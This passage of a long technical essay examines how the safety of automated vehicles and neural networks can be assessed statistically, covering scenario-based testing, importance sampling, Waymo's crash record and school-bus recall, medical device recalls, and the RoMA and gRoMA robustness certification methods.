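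The regulation requires the manufacturer to set its own acceptance criteria. A footnote suggests a non-binding figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicles carry no unreasonable risk compared with similar human-driven transport.

At an average of 25 miles per hour, the European figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the American rate that RAND used for its 275-million-mile calculation. To demonstrate this rate at 95% confidence by driving alone, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years with 100 cars running day and night. A maker that adopts the European figure therefore has to support it mostly with calculations, which start from scenarios.

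Regulators still use fixed tests where the application domain is narrow enough. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited sales possible for cars that park themselves, previously capped at 1,500 registrations a year for each type. These cars may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in their path. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria. One test uses the smallest object that the car should detect, which the authority places in up to eight positions, including behind a curve on a ramp. An equally short list of tests would be hard to write for city driving.

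### Adding up scenarios

In scenario-based testing, engineers put the car into chosen situations instead of waiting for them to arise. A scenario class, such as "another car cuts in", has parameters like speed and distance, and each test fixes their values. The results can support an estimate of risk if the engineers also know how often each class occurs:

crashes per hour = Σ fᵢ · pᵢ,

where fᵢ is the number of times per hour that the car meets class i, and pᵢ is the probability that such a meeting ends in a crash. This is the calculation for raindrops on a lens again, with traffic situations in place of weather.

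The frequencies come from recorded driving. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) describes how to label the recordings with tags such as "braking" or "leading vehicle", search for the combination of tags that defines a scenario class, and count the matches per hour. The probabilities come from tests, usually in simulation.

Suppose a manufacturer has tested three classes of scenario. The fourth row of the table shows a class nobody thought of, in which something falls off a lorry ahead.

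| Scenario class | Times per hour | Crash probability each time | Crashes per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Pedestrian crosses | 5 | 1 in 2,500,000 | 2 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 |
| Load falls off a lorry | 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 10 |

The maker reports 5 crashes per million hours, but the true rate is 15. The missing class accounts for one encounter in 7,500 but causes two thirds of the crashes. Running more tests of the first three classes would make the estimate of 5 more precise but would not bring it closer to 15.

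The maker can test whether its list of scenarios is complete by checking it against recordings. If it finds nothing outside the list in 3,000 hours, it can state at 95% confidence that unlisted scenarios occur less than once in 1,000 hours. They could still cause up to 1,000 crashes per million hours if every one ended in a crash. Lowering that limit to one crash per million hours would take 3 million hours of recordings. Like the exposure data for rain, these recordings can come from other cars and remain usable after a software update.

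The simulations of a listed class can also leave out situations that matter. If none of the simulated pedestrians carries an umbrella, the estimate for "pedestrian crosses" will be too low, however many crossings the maker simulates. Classes can also overlap, as when a car cuts in just as somebody steps off the kerb, and the sum is exact only if every situation belongs to exactly one class.

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) reverses the calculation to get an acceptance limit for each class. If the authority tolerates one crash per million hours from cut-ins, and cut-ins happen twice an hour, the car may crash in at most one in 2 million cut-ins. But the proposal applies the same tolerable rate to every class, so a system with 50 classes could crash 50 times as often as one with a single class. A maker could also pass more easily by splitting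 a difficult class into several. Dividing one total tolerable rate among the classes, as makers of injectors do with their basic events, would avoid this.

Another suggestion is to do without frequencies. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) argues that complete and accurate data on behaviour are hard to collect for all types of scenario, so it measures what share of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous. It gives a theorem that comparing highly automated vehicles by this measure produces roughly the same result as comparing them by crash probability. The measure may help an engineer choose between two designs, but an assessor checking a limit in deaths per hour still needs the frequencies.

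### Simulating rare crashes

Very small probabilities are hard to estimate even with a fast simulator. Suppose one in a million cut-ins leads to a crash. As with road deaths, estimating this probability to within 20% requires about 96 crashes, so testers would have to simulate about 96 million ordinary cut-ins.

Importance sampling reduces this number. Testers make dangerous situations more common than they are in real traffic, then give each crash a weight that corrects for the change. If f(x) is the probability of situation x in traffic and f*(x) is its probability in the test, then

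crash probability ≈ (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ) / f*(xᵢ),

where I is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. If testers make a very short gap 1,000 times as common as it is on the road, each crash in such a gap counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, tried this on cut-ins. Of the 403,581 lane changes from a driving study in Ann Arbor, Michigan, they built their traffic model from the 173,692 in which the two cars were getting closer. A search procedure then adjusted the test distribution to make crashes frequent. The method was 2,000 to 20,000 times as fast as ordinary simulation, so 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles on the road.

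The speed-up does not correct errors in f(x). Crashes occur in the tail of the distribution, where there are few recordings, so the researchers had to fit a curve. For one variable, the reciprocal of the time to collision, an exponential curve and a Pareto curve fitted almost equally well, and they chose the exponential because it was simpler. A Pareto curve can have a much heavier tail. With a moderately heavy tail (shape parameter 0.1) and the same average, values more than ten times the average are about twelve times as common as under the exponential. As with the springs, the data are not enough to determine which tail is right, and here the choice could change the estimated crash rate severalfold.

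The car in the experiment was also a mathematical model, so the simulation did not test how a camera and a trained network would perceive the other vehicle. This matters because importance sampling works well only if the testers know roughly which conditions cause failures. For a car that perceives other vehicles reliably, short gaps are an obvious place to look. But a car whose network fails to detect silver trailers at dusk may hit one even when the gap is long, and a test that concentrates on short gaps will hardly ever sample that case.

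*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world creates false confidence, and that failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to the physical vehicle. One remedy is to adjust the simulated traffic until it produces realistic numbers of crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) does this by scaling the probabilities of various human errors until the mix of simulated crashes matches accident statistics. The method assumes that the crashes due to each error rise in proportion to how often people make it, which the paper calls "simplifying but necessary". This should make the simulated human drivers more realistic, but it doesn't show that a neural network responds to simulated rain as it would to real rain.

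### The case for a statistical foundation

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that testers following current practice cannot tell when to stop or how much risk remains afterwards. (This is Xingyu Zhao, who worked on the Bayesian mileage calculations, not Ding Zhao of the cut-in study.) Makers often measure coverage, the share of listed situations they have tested. But a car can handle every listed situation safely in testing and still have an unknown crash rate, because coverage does not account for how often each situation occurs or how many variants of it would have gone wrong.

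They also question whether scenario tests are always better than ordinary driving at making a car safer. Suppose a car has one flaw, which appears in one of every 10,000 situations on the road, and the maker can run 10,000 tests. If it samples situations as they occur in traffic, it has a 37% chance of missing the flaw. If it instead divides the tests equally among 100 scenario classes, and the flaw affects only one class, the result depends on how common that class is. If the class makes up a thousandth of driving, a tenth of its situations trigger the flaw, and 100 tests will almost certainly find it. If the class makes up a tenth of driving, only one in 1,000 of its situations triggers the flaw, and the maker has a 90% chance of missing it. Equal division helps when the flaw is in an unusually rare class and hurts when it is in a common one, but nobody knows in advance which class contains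 the flaw.

Zhao and colleagues propose testing whether the failure rate estimated in simulation lies within a stated distance of the rate estimated on the road, at a stated confidence. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%), and a simulator produces 45 in 2,000 (2.25%). The test requires 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points. The calculated confidence is 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence only to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs and just passes. The maker then runs 50,000 simulations and obtains a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

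That narrow interval applies only to the simulator. The real failure rate may differ by up to two points, so it could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%. The original 500 road scenarios alone give a range of about 1.8% to 5%, so the simulations have added nothing to what the assessor knew about the real rate. They would help only if the maker had a tighter bound on the simulator's error, which would require more road data or good independent reasons to trust the simulated physics.

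The difficulty grows when failures are rare. A few hundred road scenarios will normally include no crashes, so a simulator that never produces crashes would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues recognise this and suggest combining the comparison with evidence about how engineers built the simulator, but they leave the method for future work. Their example uses near-misses because these are common enough to count. Crash rates must then be estimated from near-misses, and a ratio of crashes to near-misses taken from human drivers may not apply to a car that makes different mistakes.

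I think their argument is right, and it also applies to their own proposal. An assessor can use statistics to see how weak a simulator's evidence is, which is useful, but the missing information still has to come from driving on real roads.

### What a safety case can combine

A safety case is useful because no single test covers all these risks. Suppose a maker wants to support the European figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Fault injection can put an upper bound on the chips' contribution, and simulation can estimate the contribution of the listed scenarios, while track tests check the simulator at a few points. For unlisted scenarios, the maker has its 3,000 hours of recordings, which show that they occur less than once in 1,000 hours. The safety case explains how these results fit together, and an assessor can look for gaps.

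To estimate deaths from unlisted scenarios, the maker also has to estimate how often such a scenario would kill somebody. If its experts put this at one in 10,000, the contribution is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which already uses up the whole allowance. If the experts are wrong by a factor of ten, so is the result. They cannot test their estimate, because nobody knows what the scenarios are. The conclusion of the safety case depends mostly on this guess, even though the other parts may rest on millions of simulated runs.

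Under the 2022 European regulation, the authority makes such judgements. It carries out targeted spot checks and tests, and once the assessment is complete to its "satisfaction", it deems the remaining risk acceptable. The maker must also describe the uncertainty of its results, which at least gives the authority something to question. Such judgement need not be lax, since the experts on Sizewell B did not accept that its software met the original limit. A fixed test, by contrast, encourages makers to tune their cars to pass it, as Zhao and Lam's team pointed out.

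The Sizewell experts could analyse the program's code, but some newer cars use "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network does everything from perception to driving decisions. In an October paper for the UN drafting group, Japan raised concerns that such a system's decision-making is opaque, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. A safety case for such a car has fewer separate components to assess, so it relies more on tests of the whole vehicle.

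The Netherlands has proposed going further towards assessing organisations instead of products. Makers would have an audited management system for AI, and would not need product-specific AI tests or a new approval for each model update. This would save much work, but a harmful update could reach the road without an outside assessor having tested it, and the maker might discover the problem only through monitoring.

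In the United States, an automated vehicle may go on sale without an outside assessment. NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

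## What records from products in use have shown

Once a product is on sale, its users test it far more than its maker could. The new UN rules will require makers of automated vehicles to monitor how their vehicles perform in use, and some results are already public. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

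### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table compares these estimates with the number of crashes the robotaxis had, regardless of fault. The intervals use the exact Poisson method that Waymo applies to its crash rates. They ignore uncertainty in the human estimates, which makes little difference because those estimates are based on billions of miles.

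| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with about 93. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% lower, at 88 compared with 169, probably because a robotaxi can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

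Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. But it includes fatal crashes in the first row of the table, so its robotaxis had at most three, leaving aside any crash whose police report it could not obtain. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives figures for human drivers on similar streets that work out at about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or six over Waymo's distance. A fleet with the same rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so three would not be enough to show that Waymo's cars are involved in fatal crashes less often than human drivers, though one or none would be.

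The human benchmark starts from police crash reports and official mileage for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars, then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but a robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has had one in 100. Counting vehicles gives one per 100 miles in both cases.

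Reporting rules also differ: robotaxi companies must tell NHTSA about every crash in which anybody alleges an injury, while about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for the unreported ones. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably favour human drivers a little.

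### Objections to the comparison

Waymo did the calculation itself, although it publishes the data and used a method from a peer-reviewed paper on its first 56.7 million miles. Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check. They took 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024 and removed those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved manual driving. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

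Teoh and colleagues say their judgements were subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. I am more worried by how much the human benchmark depends on the method. For human drivers in San Francisco, they calculated 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo calculated 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of streets, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo concentrated on the places where its cars drive. Both methods show a large reduction in injury crashes in the city, 76% in one case and 90% in the other, so the reduction seems real, though its exact size is uncertain.

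Other evidence does not rely on police reports. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. It found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage figures but cannot measure crash rates. The mix differs from that of human drivers as would be expected from Waymo's results.

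Another objection is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Somebody was injured, or may have been, in 15 of the 33 crashes with an occupied car but only 6 of the 31 with an empty one. If every car had carried passengers and crashed as often, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%. That difference matters when judging how well the software drives. For a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, having fewer people at risk is a benefit, unless empty cars add a lot of traffic.

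The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by drunk and distracted people. A self-driving car could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo has compared its software with such a driver in simulation, but nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so the company cannot calculate their crash rate.

Finally, the result is specific to one application domain. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. None of the five areas has much snow, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them. The figures also combine every software version since driverless service began. Waymo is right that splitting them up would leave too little data for each version, but the combined figure of 82% does not describe the version on the road today.

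### Robotaxis and school buses

American traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted that December, attributes the error to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make the car move off.

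This was a systematic fault, and all 3,067 vehicles with the software had it. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July, according to NHTSA, but the fault could not have shown up in those miles because it was introduced in the August release.

Monitoring then led to a fairly quick response. The first known case came on 22 September, engineers found the cause in October after noticing that illegal school bus passes had become more frequent, and Waymo updated every car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said its fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

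The passes continued, however. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete. The agency will now examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

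Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). In January, its chief safety officer said that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week (Education Week, 2026).

Neither side's figures show whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came almost a year after that. If 60% of the incidents came in the 51 weeks after the fix and 40% in the nine weeks before it, the number per week would have fallen by nearly three quarters. A majority of incidents after the fix therefore shows that the problem continued, but the fix may still have reduced it. Waymo's count of citations is also weak evidence, because the police do not see every violation and the months since March include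 the summer holidays.

The later incidents may also have a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the American accident investigators, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A software test for the original fault might have found nothing wrong with this car, because the mistake came from the remote assistance service.

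### How a good average can hide a fault

Waymo's low injury rate is compatible with its trouble with school buses, because encounters with loading buses make up a tiny share of driving. If the fleet met 3,000 stopped school buses a week, wrongly passed one in 1,000 of them, and injured a child in one of every 1,000 wrong passes, the fault would injure a child about once in six years. In October 2025, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, a distance over which human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes and Waymo, at its average rate, 1.3. The bus fault would add 0.003 a week, so the 82% reduction in injury crashes would look the same with or without it.

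An assessor who checks only the average would therefore approve the car. That might be the right decision for public safety overall, but it would leave a known danger to children in place. Every car in the fleet also has the same fault because it runs the same software, whereas one human driver's failure to stop is little evidence of how the next driver will behave. As the company adds cars, the number of dangerous passes grows.

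Separate limits for particular situations can catch such faults. FDA's rules for glucose monitors, for example, forbid certain dangerous readings however accurate the monitor is on average. An assessor could similarly limit the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which a robotaxi wrongly passes it. To show at 95% confidence that this rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a wrong pass. A fleet that has thousands of these encounters a week could collect that many in a few months of the school year.

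### Recalls of medical devices

Glucose sensors show how a product can become dangerous without any change to its design. In November 2025, Abbott told users of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors to stop using certain lots, which came from one production line. According to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, these sensors gave falsely low glucose readings. A user who relies on such readings for long may eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. FDA put the recall in its most serious class. The reports do not establish that a sensor caused each death, and some harm may have gone unreported.

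An accuracy study before approval can test only the sensors that exist at the time, so it can't detect a fault that enters production later. Even if the fault had already affected one sensor in 1,000, a study with 300 sensors would have had a 74% chance of including no faulty ones. If it had included one, that sensor's readings would have made up about 0.3% of the total, far less than the share of inaccurate readings that FDA's limits allow. The study could still have failed if that sensor had produced one of the forbidden readings.

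A maker can copy a network's weights exactly, so learned software has no bad batches of this kind. But an update has a similar effect, because it puts a version on the market that was not in the tested sample.

AI medical devices that lack clinical evidence seem to have more problems once in use. In a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues searched FDA's recall records for the 950 AI-enabled medical devices authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalls were of devices without reported clinical validation. This is only an association, since makers who skip clinical studies may also be less careful in other ways, and a recall can concern a part of the device unrelated to AI. It is still a reason to doubt that monitoring after sale can replace a study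 like the one for IDx-DR.

### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

Records from use are often less detailed than an assessor would like. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines how much this matters. Its example is a safety monitor in an automated car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). A log may record a failure without recording which kind it was.

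The analysis used conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method that needs only a few stated beliefs from the assessor. Here, the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and wants to be 95% sure that it meets a somewhat looser limit. Recording kinds of failure in the log makes no difference until a failure occurs, but it makes a very large difference after one failure. The table shows how many more failure-free decisions the assessor needs to regain 95% confidence if the failure came after about 900 billion failure-free decisions.

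| What the assessor knows | Further clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| A failure occurred, kind unknown | About 10 billion |
| Kind known, and evidence that neither kind can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ | About 10 trillion |
| Kind known, but evidence only that failures as a whole cannot be that rare | No number is enough |

If 3,000 cars each made ten such decisions a second, day and night, they would take about four days to make 10 billion decisions and more than ten years to make 10 trillion.

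Knowing more about a failure can make the assessor less confident in the monitor, because a good monitor might fail almost only by intervening needlessly and miss a real danger perhaps once in 10¹⁵ decisions. Such a monitor could easily be responsible if the log records only "a failure", but if the log records a missed danger, a bad monitor is a much more likely explanation. An assessor who cannot rule out this type of good monitor has to take this into account. Without a lower limit on how rare each kind of failure can be, a single failure leaves the assessor with no confidence in the monitor.

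An assessor who uses the worst-case method on the coarse log may therefore believe that the conclusion is cautious when it is not. To avoid this, Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failures and keeping the lowest confidence. With two unlabelled failures, the assessor would try two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each.

The numbers are huge because the target is extreme and the method is deliberately pessimistic, and Salako and Muhammad do not connect the monitor's failure rate to crashes. I would not use the factor of 1,000 as a general estimate of the effect of missing detail. But missing detail is a practical problem, because a list of school bus incidents that does not separate the August software fault from a remote assistant's wrong answer cannot show whether the software fix worked.

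Labelling each failure can also be difficult. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, engineers cannot tell from the log whether braking was necessary. They have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, including how other drivers would have reacted, so the label's accuracy depends on the simulation's accuracy.

### Using these records in an approval

Records from use have two advantages over every test before approval. They come from real conditions, including some that nobody thought to test, such as the combination of a bus, a courtesy feature and a new prediction method. There are also enough of them to count fairly rare events. The 100 cars running day and night in RAND's calculation would take about twelve years to drive Waymo's 271 million miles, while Waymo's fleet of October 2025, at two million miles a week, would take about 2.6 years.

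But the first users of a product must use it before any such record exists. If a fault harms one user in 100,000, about 300,000 people must use the product before there is a 95% chance that it has harmed anyone, and the evidence is then that person's injury. Salako and Muhammad mention that a company can limit the damage by releasing a small fleet first and enlarging it as safe operation accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an idea of how fast the fleet could grow. A fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a serious crash has about a 91% chance of driving one million more without one, but only a 50% chance of driving another 10 million. Staged release still exposes some people to each new version, but fewer than a full release would.

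Assessors also need to re-examine the records whenever the product changes. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. After a software update, an assessor could keep the evidence about how often cars meet school buses, but would need new evidence that the updated cars stop for them.

Outside assessors cannot calculate crash rates for most robotaxi companies, because the companies publish little or no mileage data and no national rule requires them to. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo. They recommend that NHTSA collect mileage by month, location and type of operation, and record whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before each crash.

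## Certifying a network by sampling perturbed inputs

Fleet records are available only after customers have taken the risk. Before release, a tester can create more test cases from a limited set of labelled images by altering them. A photograph of a truck still shows a truck after a little noise is added, so one labelled photograph provides thousands of test cases with known answers. Several methods use these tests to make a numerical claim about robustness. Depending on the method, the claim covers random changes, every possible change up to some size, or the changes that a particular attack finds.

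### RoMA

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, set out to measure how often a random perturbation makes a network confidently wrong. An image classifier gives each category a score between 0 and 1, and the category with the highest score is its answer. RoMA (short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment) starts from one image and has five steps:

1. Make many randomly perturbed copies of the image, usually 1,000, in which no pixel value changes by more than a fixed amount. Most of the experiments used 0.04, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is about ten of the 256 brightness levels.
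2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest score that any wrong category gets.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal curve, using the Anderson-Darling test, which is sensitive to the ends of a distribution.
4. If they do not, replace each score x by (x^λ − 1)/λ, where software picks the λ that brings the scores closest to a normal curve, and test again. This is the Box-Cox transformation. If the scores fail again, the method returns no result.
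5. Work out how many standard deviations separate the average score from a chosen limit, 0.6 in the experiments, and read off the normal curve how often a score will exceed that limit.

This method applies margin sampling to a network's scores instead of a spring's force. In one example, the wrong-category scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The limit of 0.6 was therefore about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and roughly 4% of perturbed copies should exceed it. Levy and Katz had made 10,000 copies of this image, so they could have counted the 400 or so failures directly. In a second example, after the scores were transformed, the limit was 3.7 standard deviations above their average, which corresponds to about one failure in 10,000. The normal curve becomes useful here because 1,000 copies would usually contain no failures to count.

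RoMA ignores wrong answers with a confidence score below 0.6, because Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when it is that unsure. The result is therefore meaningful only for a product that gives such warnings. RoMA draws its perturbations at random and explicitly excludes malicious attackers, so it measures robustness to random perturbation, even though Levy and Katz call the failures "adversarial inputs".

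Levy and Katz tested RoMA on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. Without the transformation, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images gave normally distributed scores. With it, RoMA returned a result for about 90% of the images in one experiment and 82% in another. The average leaves out the remaining images, which may be no different from the rest or may be the most fragile. The estimated failure rate ranged from 0.6% of perturbed copies for trucks to 2.9% for cats. Levy and Katz suggest using such differences in certification, for instance by setting a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs.

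### From one image to a whole category

A buyer wants to know about images that nobody has tested yet. gRoMA, which Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) introduced in *gRoMA*, draws a sample of images from one category, runs RoMA on each image that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far this average is likely to be from the average over all such images. For n independent results that must lie between a and b,

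P(error of t or more) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt² / (b − a)²).

The experiment used 100 images per category and an error t of five percentage points. Each result is a probability between 0 and 1, so b − a is 1 and the upper bound on the chance of a larger error is 1.21. This bound is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Levy and colleagues instead took the range from the data, as five standard deviations on either side of the average, and calculated that the chance of a larger error was below 0.16% in every category.

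Hoeffding's inequality does not allow a and b to be estimated from 100 results, because they must be limits that no result can cross. If one image in 100 were so fragile that almost any perturbation changed its classification, a sample of 100 would still have a 37% chance of containing none. Using the full range from 0 to 1 avoids this problem and requires only about 1,060 images for a five-point margin at 99% confidence.

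That margin is still more than ten times the largest difference between categories, whose average robustness scores ran from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. The airplane images showed only one type of airliner, the Airbus A320, which probably raised their score. The network also misclassified 6.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, which gRoMA would skip, so a user would see many more errors on clean images than the scores imply for perturbed ones.

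### Checking the estimates

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space into regions, proves whether the network behaves safely in each, and adds up the unsafe volume. On six small artificial networks, RoMA came within one percentage point of the exact answer. The paper also tests five networks of only about 300 neurons each from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. RoMA scored them between 97.2% and 99.2%, but Exact Count had not finished any of them after 24 hours, so there is no exact answer to check those scores against.

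In the six networks that Exact Count finished, between 10.6% and 95% of inputs were unsafe. Rates this high can be estimated without a fitted curve, since counting the failures among 10,000 random inputs would measure a rate of 10.6% to within about 0.6 percentage points. RoMA estimated that rate at 9.6%. The comparison is good evidence that sampling works when failures are common, but it does not test the extrapolation into the tail, which is the part of the method that matters when failures are rare.

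The same paper applied RoMA to language, using two versions of a classifier that decides whether a sentence is positive or negative. Both were built on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. One set of perturbations replaced words with others that an automatic measure of word similarity rated as close. The scores then followed a normal curve for 82% of the sentences with one version and 75% with the other. (Such measures often rate opposites like "good" and "bad" as similar, so some replacements may have changed the right answer as well.)

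The other set imitated typing errors by replacing single letters, and its scores were not normal even after the transformation. Levy and colleagues could test every possible letter replacement because there are few enough of them. The exact robustness was 94.61% for one version and 93.84% for the other. RoMA had estimated 94.44% and 93.94% from 500 sentences with 500 perturbed copies each. They take this as a sign that the estimates can be informative even when normality fails. That is fair for averages, but 5% to 6% of the copies failed, so almost any random sample of this size would have given a close estimate.

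### A limit from an authority and a test without the weights

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certification scheme based on these tools. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of perturbations it applies to. A tester then runs gRoMA on the product without access to its weights, and the product passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit. After a material update, the tester repeats the procedure against the same limit.

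Levy and Perl argue that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require risky systems to be safe without stating a maximum failure rate or how to verify it. Their first stage would supply part of what is missing. If an authority publishes that maximum before testing, the maker cannot choose it after seeing the results. A second assessor can also repeat the test and refute the certificate.

Industrial practice can be looser. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes the perturbation tests of Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners. If a model slightly exceeds the permitted deviation, the engineer may weaken the perturbation until the model stays within the limit. This is a sensible way to find out how much perturbation a model can tolerate, but as a certification rule it would let nearly every model pass at some perturbation strength.

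Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with a car's automatic emergency brake. They set the limit at 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, as in aviation, and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, each weighted by how often it occurs. The tester then perturbs images of pedestrians and certifies the brake if the failure rate estimated with gRoMA is no higher than 10⁻⁹.

The limit is per hour, but gRoMA estimates the share of perturbed images that the network gets wrong. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If all of them showed pedestrians, an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per image would mean about one missed image every 9,300 hours, which is over 100,000 times the hourly limit. The true rate of dangerous failures could be far lower, because few images show a pedestrian in the car's path and a braking system that examines several images in a row can tolerate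 one miss. But the tester would have to convert between the two rates before comparing them, as Pai did for the taxiing aircraft.

Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance, though they do not do so for this example. For an upper bound with a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it is

n = ln(1/0.01) / (2 · (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

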